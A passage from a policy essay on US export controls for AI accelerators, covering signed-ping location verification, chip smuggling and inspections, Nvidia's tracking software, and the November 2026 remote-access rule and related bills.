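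Peterson and colleagues presented a design but no measurements. Benson, Dowsley and Shacham (2011), in *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?*, tested a related method on a real network. They wanted to verify that a provider keeps copies of a file in several distant places to protect against disasters. They used computers across the continental United States that belonged to PlanetLab, a research network, and report that their model accurately identified which location of CloudFront, Amazon's content-delivery service, was serving each one. This is encouraging, but a provider that was trying to cheat would be a much harder test, because Amazon had no reason to disguise where CloudFront's content came from.

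Neither method can rule out another copy somewhere else. *One of our hosts in another country*, a later paper on cloud storage, likewise found that customers had lost some control over copies because data moved so easily within and between data centres. Peterson and colleagues thought extra copies mattered little for their problem, since a provider that moves an archive to save money gains nothing by storing it twice.

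That argument doesn't apply to train-7, because someone evading a location rule may well want a second copy, and a fast link can send the checkpoint in minutes. The original checkpoint could pass every test in Virginia while accelerators in Malaysia continued training from the copy. A location rule for training therefore has to cover the computation as well as the files. Peterson and colleagues also asked whether tamperproof devices at the provider's site could bind computation to a location, an idea close to current proposals for attested chips.

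### The Pentagon's digital escorts

Even if a customer could prove where the machines and every copy of the data were, people elsewhere might still have access. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. People who handled sensitive data there had to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft worked around this by having supervisors in the United States, known as digital escorts, oversee the foreign engineers.

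The escorts often lacked the expertise to supervise engineers with far more advanced technical skills, according to *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025), a follow-up to an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Top Pentagon officials told ProPublica that they hadn't known about the programme. Neither a region lock nor a timing test would have revealed that the engineers were working from abroad, because the data could stay in the approved systems.

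Microsoft promised in July 2025 to stop using engineers in China for this work, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth condemned the practice. In December 2025, President Trump signed a defense policy law that bars anyone based in China or another adversarial country from accessing the Pentagon's cloud systems.

A site full of export-controlled accelerators could have the same weakness. An engineer in Shenzhen with administrator access to a control plane in Malaysia might be able to copy checkpoints, change region labels or turn off the placement log, all while every accelerator stayed where its licence required. The Pentagon's new law deals with this kind of access by taking the engineer's location into account, but a person's location is no easier to verify than a machine's. When the engineer logs in, the system receives a network address, which the engineer can disguise by connecting through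 a server in another country.

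## How can a chip's location be checked without trusting its name?

Manufacturers design an accelerator's device key to stay inside the chip, unlike a password, which an engineer can share with a colleague in another country. A message signed with that key should therefore have come from wherever the chip is. Ping-based location verification depends on this, and would mainly be used to catch smuggling.

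### The scale of smuggling

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to the ChinaTechNews article *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

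Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. If undiscovered schemes account for half of all smuggling, the total is twice the known amount, and if they account for 90 per cent, it is ten times the known amount.

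Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace likely routes for AI chips into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Feldgoise explains that the trade is hard to police because factories outside the United States make most of the AI chips that American companies sell abroad. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at any of those sales.

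### Why GPS and network addresses are weak evidence

An operator controls its machines' names and region labels and can disguise their network addresses. Export paperwork is also easy to falsify. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure companies.

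GPS can fix a position to within about 3 metres, but a GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and then reports it. An inspector would have to trust both the receiver and the signals reaching it, inside a building that the suspect controls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a technical paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking GPS signals at as little as $200. Real signals may also not reach a chip inside a data centre. Inspectors could instead locate a chip from nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi routers, usually to within 50 to 500 metres in cities. That method relies on insecure public equipment and would typically require adding an antenna to the chip.

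IAPS considers these methods adequate for a company that depends on its good standing with regulators, but not for an owner with a moderate or strong reason to cheat. A timed reply is much less precise, with an error of between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, but it is harder to fake. Many export rules depend only on which country the chip is in, so a rough position that is hard to fake is more useful than an exact one supplied by the operator.

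### Timing a signed reply

The test needs a landmark server and a record of which device key belongs to which chip. It then goes like this:

1. The landmark server picks a new random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts a clock. Because the number is different every time, nobody can answer with a recording of an earlier reply.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends the signature back.
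3. The landmark server stops its clock and checks the signature. If the signature is correct, the reply came from that chip and not from some other computer nearby.
4. The landmark server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore gets a correct reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds. At fibre speed, 200 kilometres a millisecond, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away. In case part of the route was faster than fibre, a cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres a millisecond, which raises the limit to 600 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre and more than 17 at the speed of light, so this chip cannot be in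 Shenzhen.

Signing time and detours on the route can only make the chip seem farther away, so the limit on its distance still holds. A slow reply proves very little. A chip in Shenzhen could take 30 milliseconds to answer, but so could a chip across the street from the landmark server if the network were congested. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a failed test doesn't prove that it is somewhere else. If a chip answers late or not at all, someone has to find out why.

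Some versions narrow the estimate by assuming that signals travel at typical internet speeds, which are well below the speed of light in fibre. IAPS warns that an operator with an unusually fast private connection could mislead such a test. The limit based on the speed of light doesn't have that weakness, but it gives a larger circle of possible locations.

### Several landmarks, and sites near a border

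The 400-kilometre circle around Singapore excludes China, but it contains Singapore, southern Malaysia and part of Sumatra. If an export licence names Malaysia, one landmark server in Singapore can't show that the chip is there. Suppose a second server in Kuala Lumpur, a little over 300 kilometres from Singapore, gets a reply in 1 millisecond. The chip is then within 100 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur, or within 150 if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it can't be in Singapore. Each extra landmark adds a circle, and the chip has to be inside all of them.

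This method works less well near a border. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026), citing Tech Times. A difference of 32 kilometres changes the round-trip time by only about a third of a millisecond. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a ping might not reliably show which of the two countries a chip is in. The pending Chip Security Act wouldn't require that distinction, because neither country is under a US arms embargo.

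A site in Hanoi would be a more serious problem, because the Chinese border is only about 140 kilometres away. If a reply reached a Hanoi landmark server in 4 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere in a circle that includes Nanning, a Chinese city of several million people. To rule out China completely, the reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds if signals travelled at the speed of light in fibre, or about 0.9 milliseconds if they travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that really was in Hanoi could miss that deadline because of a detour in the local network. Regulators could put landmark servers closer to the chips, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of them near places with a high risk of diversion. But someone who took control of a landmark server could falsify its measurements, so each new one also needs protecting.

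### What the ping finds when train-7 moves

An operator who shipped an accelerator from Malaysia to Shenzhen could keep its machine name and region label, and the control plane would still list it as Malaysian. The ping would reveal the move, because Shenzhen is too far away for the landmark server in Singapore to get a signed reply within 4 milliseconds, whatever the machine is named.

Moving a job doesn't lengthen a chip's reply time. When the control plane moves train-7 from Virginia to Malaysia, the Malaysian accelerators answer the Singapore server in 4 milliseconds, just as they did the day before. The challenge contains a random number and nothing about the chip's work, so the reply would locate the chip equally well if it were idle.

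### Inspections and the Super Micro case

The traditional alternative is to inspect the site in person. In the inspections that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the inspector counts the chips, reads a random sample of serial numbers and compares them with BIS's records. Those records are patchy because export filings and licence applications show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many it has now. Operators in the Data Center Validated End User programme are an exception because they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

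An inspector can also be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, including an executive and a senior employee, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the scheme replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing copied manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

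If the allegations are true, the inspection failed because it relied on stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming who the company's representatives are and testing whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to turn on a chip in person and have it sign a message with its device key, as in the second step of the ping. A dummy server could not produce that signature.

Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, particularly now that AI can generate live video. An auditor can make faking harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

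BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If an owner had sold a tenth of its chips to smugglers, 30 random requests would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9^30). Avellar and Grunewald think the burden would be small, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a switched serial number.

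Inspections can cover chips that can't be pinged, such as those in crates between the factory and the data centre, which have no power or network connection. If smugglers divert a chip on the way, the first sign may be that it never comes online where it should.

### Comparing the methods

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026, Feldgoise and CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen sorted these approaches into five families: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and the ping. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and the ping met all four criteria.

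| Method | Georgetown's finding | Avellar and Grunewald's effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Meets all four criteria | High |
| Mail-in inspection | Falls short on security | High |
| Video inspection | Falls short on security | Medium |
| Inventory software | Falls short on security | Not rated |
| GPS and network-based location | Falls short on security | Not rated |
| Ping-based location verification | Meets all four criteria | High |

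Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspections more highly than Georgetown does, but they assume short deadlines and trained staff at embassies. Neither exists yet, so Georgetown's caution seems reasonable for now. If staff had each chip sign a message on arrival, it would be much harder to pass off a replica.

The Georgetown team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings, which suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on a single doubtful assumption. The result doesn't show how much smuggling pings would prevent. Feldgoise says the extra cost of evading the checks would deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many.

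Inspectors would still be needed alongside the ping. At the supercomputing centre's failure rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would break each year and stop answering. To anyone checking remotely, they would look like stolen chips. Feldgoise recommends supplementing the ping with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious cases. He would initially let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria.

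The ping itself would be cheap. IAPS estimated that a software-only system to counter smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a full-scale system would cost under $1 million for the firmware (the software built into the chip) and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That is about $37,500 each, so even at the highest estimate, a year of the landmark servers would cost about as much as 330 chips. Smugglers may be taking more than 200,000 chips a year into China. Neither estimate includes the investigators who would have to act on the results, and BIS may find them harder to pay for.

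### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has already built part of such a system. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a way to check a chip's location by timing its communication with Nvidia's servers.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. This free software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme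 to qualify as official partners.

This change matters because the operators most likely to rent chips to strangers will no longer be able to opt out. But Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia hasn't announced a start date, a list of chips covered or a penalty for operators who refuse. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 accelerators. That is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years.

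According to a Tech Times account relayed by Voltgrid, the software's signed reports, which distinguish it from an ordinary inventory list, work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That would leave out the H100 and H200. The limit may be in Nvidia's software rather than the older chips, since Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version of the ping already works on the H100.

### If someone extracts the key

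The ping locates whatever holds the device key, which is normally the chip. But Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key. Smugglers have that access and plenty of time to try. If they succeeded, another device could sign correctly, the landmark server would accept its signature, and the chip could be anywhere.

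Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint, a pattern in its hardware that distinguishes it from other chips of the same model. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in what they call "small-scale tests". Such tests can't reveal rare mistakes. Suppose one pair of chips in 10,000 had fingerprints too similar to tell apart. Ten chips form only 45 pairs, so a test on ten would almost certainly find no errors, but in a fleet of 100,000, each chip would be indistinguishable from about ten others.

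The designers would also need to tie the fingerprint to a reply that arrives within milliseconds. If measuring the fingerprint took a whole second, light could travel 150,000 kilometres each way in that time, so the reply would show only that the chip was somewhere on Earth. For now, the method is a promising backup for the device key, but it is not reliable enough to use alone.

### The chip industry's objections

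In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's own staff were more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

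Foster also said that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked. His account is one side's memory of a conversation, and he is a politician who wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence. Less than three weeks after the article appeared, the company announced that it would require a class of customers to use location software. That makes it hard to call location checks "infeasible", at least for newer chips that are online, though "untested" is still fair because nobody has run a large network of landmark servers against smugglers trying to defeat it.

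Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale", because chips sit inside servers within opaque, many-layered systems. This would be a strong argument against following every chip continuously through the supply chain, but it is weaker against an occasional ping, which needs only a working connection and a signed reply.

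Nvidia objects on security grounds, saying its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that it doesn't want them either and that the bill doesn't require them. A ping reveals little beyond the chip's rough distance from the landmark server, and IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips without allowing anyone to monitor them unilaterally. Still, any code that answers outside messages gives attackers something new to probe. Avellar and Grunewald want that code to have only a limited connection to the rest of the chip.

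Nvidia also has some reason to worry that location checks could lead to stricter controls. The IAPS paper that recommends the checks lists "region locking" as one way regulators could use the results. Region locking would disable a chip whose location nobody could verify. A manufacturer could build the location ping without this lock, but a government that had the ping might later ask for the lock too.

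Supporters reply that an imperfect check would still improve on what BIS has now. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as so limited that cracking down on smuggling "has proved almost impossible". Feldgoise thinks the realistic aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings, since no system will stop every chip. For that, a list of 5,000 chips that stopped responding after passing through one reseller would be very useful, even if a few hundred turned out to be broken. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let American companies export more chips safely, because BIS would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling.

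That argument assumes that a chip in an approved country is being used acceptably. Tech Policy Press gives the example of an accelerator in a Singapore server that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. In either case, a nearby landmark server would get the same signed reply in the same fraction of a millisecond.

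## Does knowing a chip's location help when its user is abroad?

A company in Shanghai that US export law bars from buying an AI chip could still use one in Singapore. Remote access of this kind, usually through a cloud provider, is the simplest way around a location rule, because the chip stays at its approved site and passes every location check.

The company can rent a thousand accelerators in Malaysia for five years and run every job on the same racks, so nothing needs to be remapped as it was when train-7 moved. The company sends in code and data and gets back a trained model. Until November 2026, such a rental usually broke no US law.

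### What Chinese companies have rented

Tan (2026) collects the best-known cases of Chinese companies using Nvidia chips abroad in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. The next month Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal to use 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a cloud provider in Japan. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in other Southeast Asian data centres.

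Tan says that INF Tech's chips were enough to fine-tune a leading model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That is probably right for the largest models of 2026 but less so for slightly older ones. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, so 2,300 of them match roughly 5,200 H100s. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours to train. At the same efficiency, the 2,300 B200s could do that much training in about eight months, and Tencent's 15,000 could do it in less than six weeks.

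IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise its supply of advanced computing power by about 60 per cent in 2026. That is the same order of magnitude as the 450,000 or more chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025, although the two estimates use different units. Location checks could help find the smuggled chips, but the rented chips would all pass them.

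A single company can face questions about both remote access to chips and their diversion. Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. The United States is also criminally investigating it on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police checked its premises. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia.

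If those servers went on to China, a working ping system would have given the authorities an early warning. If they stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers rented them, every reply would have arrived on time, and the rental itself might have been lawful. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that he was back in the job by 4 December.

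### Why renting was not exporting

US export law regulates items, and a cloud customer doesn't receive one. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud falls outside its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains the reasoning using the similar case of software. BIS treats sending code abroad, or offering it there for download, as an export. It has not treated a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export if the foreigner can't download the program.

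As a result, the rules restricted buying chips much more than renting them. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the ownership-based licence requirement of 2023 still applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore couldn't buy a rack of B200s without a licence, but it could rent an identical rack from another firm in Malaysia.

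Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. A sale from Nvidia to an American data centre isn't an export, so BIS had no licence in which to set conditions about the data centre's customers. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably do this, but that they prefer to rent in other countries because the US government has more power to collect intelligence on its own soil.

Renting chips remotely has always carried some legal risk. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) warns that giving a foreign customer access to controlled technology, such as technical designs, can count as an export even if the hardware does not move. Americans may also need a licence to support certain foreign activities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have restricted foreign data centres by attaching conditions to their chip licences, but it seldom did. One exception came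 in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of some chip exports to China.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely abandoned this hands-off approach abroad with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company covered by the 2023 requirement, such as one with a Chinese parent.

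Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 (1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers), and

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

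A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. INF Tech's rental would be roughly seven times the threshold and Tencent's 45 times. A customer who stayed just below the threshold with H100s would need more than four and a half years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between connected buildings. BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. That fairly describes the system that moved train-7. If two linked sites in Malaysia each gave a Chinese customer 600 H100s, neither would reach the 12 million TPP threshold alone, but together they would have 19.2 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The rule gives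 some operators a legal reason to make their systems less location-transparent.

A new customer can also create a licence requirement without any chip moving. If a Malaysian operator bought H100s to serve local banks and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory, BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Operators that were supplying such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call the assertions in the rule's text about whether earlier rentals were legal "significant but contestable".

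The rule is less strict than the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) suggests in describing it as one to "block" Chinese AI firms from remote access. Rentals below the threshold need no licence, and BIS will consider applications for larger ones case by case. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks videos on a social network. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could use the same accelerators to rank videos or to train a language model, so applying the exemption depends on someone knowing what the chips are doing.

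The rule's largest gap is inside the United States. It applies to the export, re-export or foreign transfer of a chip, so it doesn't cover an accelerator that Nvidia sold to an operator in Virginia. Suppose a Chinese company owns train-7 and rents 1,024 H100s for it, with a combined TPP of about 16.4 million. The operator would need a licence if the chips were in Malaysia but not if they were in Virginia, so in this case remapping changes the legal position, and a Chinese customer could benefit from moving its work to America.

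BIS also kept some location-based rules. It now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

Sellers of Nvidia chips soon responded to the rule by telling cloud companies that they wouldn't supply them if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). That is much stricter than the rule, presumably because refusing all such business is easier than checking whether each customer stays below 12 million TPP. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed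 or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the use of a chip without relying on an earlier or later transfer. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, and the new one was still awaiting a vote there in July. The 2027 defence bill contains a separate remote-access licence.

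The House text, as Freshfields summarise it, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location. The person must know that the access is remote, or be negligent in not knowing. The chip can be in Virginia or Malaysia, and the user doesn't have to be in a different country from the chip, so a foreign customer across the street from a data centre could be covered.

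The Senate's version, S. 3519, has a narrower definition. It covers only "foreign persons of concern", meaning the governments of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, organisations located or headquartered in those countries, and people under their jurisdiction. It is also limited to "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents machines and decides what to run on them.

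The Senate text leaves out customers who use "platform as a service", in which the provider manages the machines and the customer supplies code and data. IAPS point out that a company could train its model on such a platform instead of renting the machines directly, and they recommend adding platforms to the bill. The gap matters especially for location-transparent computing, because an engineer who submits train-7 to a managed service and lets the provider choose the machines is using a platform. The bill would therefore not cover the kind of service in which the user has the least contact with a particular chip.

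| | BIS rule of November 2026 | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | The chip's export, transfer or change of use | Use over a network | Use through rented infrastructure |
| Whose use matters | Companies headquartered in embargoed countries or Macau | Foreign persons, with details left to BIS | People and organisations tied to four countries, Hong Kong or Macau |
| Items covered | Advanced AI chips and related software and technology | Anything subject to BIS's export regulations | Items on BIS's control list |
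| Managed training platforms | Yes, if they supply enough computing power | Yes | No |
| Chips inside the United States | No | Yes | Yes, on the wording of its definition |

The House text is broad enough to cover "software as a service", which includes using a finished AI model through a website. Some members of Congress may want it to. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to foreign nationals, but IAPS found it unclear whether the requirement legally covered people who used the models online without receiving the weights. A law broad enough to clearly cover those users would also give BIS power over a lot of ordinary software.

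Neither version would restrict any rentals by itself. BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items, countries and uses require a licence. It could, for instance, require cloud providers to verify that each customer and end user is either unrestricted or licensed. Providers in the United States or abroad could face civil or criminal penalties for breaking the rules.

### An account can stand for someone else

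Both the November rule and the bills change the main question from where the chip is to who is using it. To answer it, a cloud provider runs a know-your-customer check on who the customer is and who owns it. But the provider deals with the customer through an account, which is a kind of name. As with train-7, the name can stay the same while what it refers to changes.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur with Malaysian directors rents 2,000 H100s. The provider checks the company's registration, owners and bank, and finds no connection to China. A month later the company sells its login details to a laboratory in Hangzhou. The account, invoices and machines stay the same, and the laboratory can connect through a virtual private network that makes its traffic appear to come from Malaysia. BIS's rule covers indirect access, so the arrangement would need a licence, but the provider might never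 find out that the login details were sold.

Physical security keys don't solve this problem. A provider could give each customer a key for logging in, which would make it harder to pass the account to someone else, but it would prove only that the holder of the key had logged in. A Malaysian employee could log in with their own key and then submit the Hangzhou laboratory's code. The ping works because a signal can't travel faster than light, but no comparable physical limit prevents one person from acting for another.

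Ownership is also hard to establish. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but anonymous shell companies can hide these ties. Tan adds that a customer can disguise the size of a large training job by spreading it across several clusters, since each provider would see only its own part of the job.

These checks should work better for very large rentals. A company with three employees and no products would struggle to explain why it needed 15,000 B200s at a cost of $1.2 billion. To rent that many while keeping every account below BIS's threshold, a customer would need about 45 accounts at unlinked data centres, each with a plausible company behind it. Splitting the chips this way would also make them harder to use for one training run. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would take only seven such accounts, so smaller operations could more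 easily go unnoticed.

It is less clear who would do the checking. The US Government Accountability Office has found that export controls on hardware alone strain BIS's resources, as Tan notes. Most of the work would therefore fall on cloud providers, which lose a paying customer each time they find a problem. Providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, though they have the technical means. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). That would help providers that want to cooperate, but one that was hiding a customer would have no reason to report that customer.

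Tan suggests applying strict checks first to companies already on the US trade blacklist and their affiliates, and auditing any customer whose use passes a certain size. This seems a sensible use of limited staff, because it would leave small customers mostly alone and focus on cases where a false identity is hardest to maintain.

### The case for and against restricting rentals

The simplest argument for controlling remote access is consistency. If a Chinese company's use of 15,000 B200s threatens US security, the threat is much the same whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Japan. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security likewise presents its rule as aligning remote access with its controls on physical shipments in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access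 to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Renting has one practical advantage over exporting chips. A provider can end a rental in minutes, whereas a chip in Shenzhen is hard to recover. A government that allowed rentals could still cut them off later, but doing so wouldn't take back a model that the customer had already trained and downloaded.

Supporters also see controls as a bargaining tool. The Trump administration has used its power over chip licences in trade talks, including to secure access to Chinese rare earth minerals. A Chinese company that can rent B200s has less reason to want permission to buy an older H200, so closing the rental route would make that permission more valuable. Tan notes that Congress could create some leverage just by giving BIS the power, even if the agency never used it.

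Opponents reply that the United States can use this leverage only once. They would rather save it until Chinese AI looks more dangerous, and they worry about retaliation. In 2025, Beijing imposed sweeping limits on rare earth exports after Washington extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. The limits were also partly a response to US tariffs. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. President Trump suggested in November 2026 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. The new rule came out the same day, as Trump left for a trip that was to include a meeting with Xi Jinping.

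The intelligence argument for allowing rentals is stronger for American data centres than for foreign ones. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners overseas. If Chinese laboratories train their models on American clouds, US agencies might learn what those models can do. That is a reason to be cautious about blocking rentals in Virginia, but it gives little support for allowing INF Tech's rental in Indonesia or Tencent's from a Japanese provider. The November rule restricts foreign data centres and leaves American ones alone, so it may push Chinese customers towards the places where the United States can watch them most easily. Tan sees the same shift as a reason to restrict both at once.

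If SemiAnalysis's figure of $12.58 billion is roughly right, revenue has already been lost, although delayed business may return once operators have licences. Data centres in Southeast Asia also have a lot to lose, because Chinese customers have reserved much of their new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. Some operators may switch to Chinese chips to avoid American checks on their customers. Chinese chipmakers currently have few to spare for export, so a large switch looks unlikely in the next year or two but more plausible over the length of those contracts.

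Governments in the region may resent American rules about who can use buildings in their countries. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. But it would need help from those governments to investigate a suspicious tenant, as it did when its agents went to Megaspeed's premises with Singapore police.

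## Can one training run be spread over sites in several countries?

So far train-7 has run at one site at a time, in Virginia or in Malaysia, but a training run can also use both at once. Leading AI companies already train single models across several data centres, and smaller groups have trained models on machines on several continents. Rules that limit how much training any one site can do are the most vulnerable to this, because each site does only part of the work.

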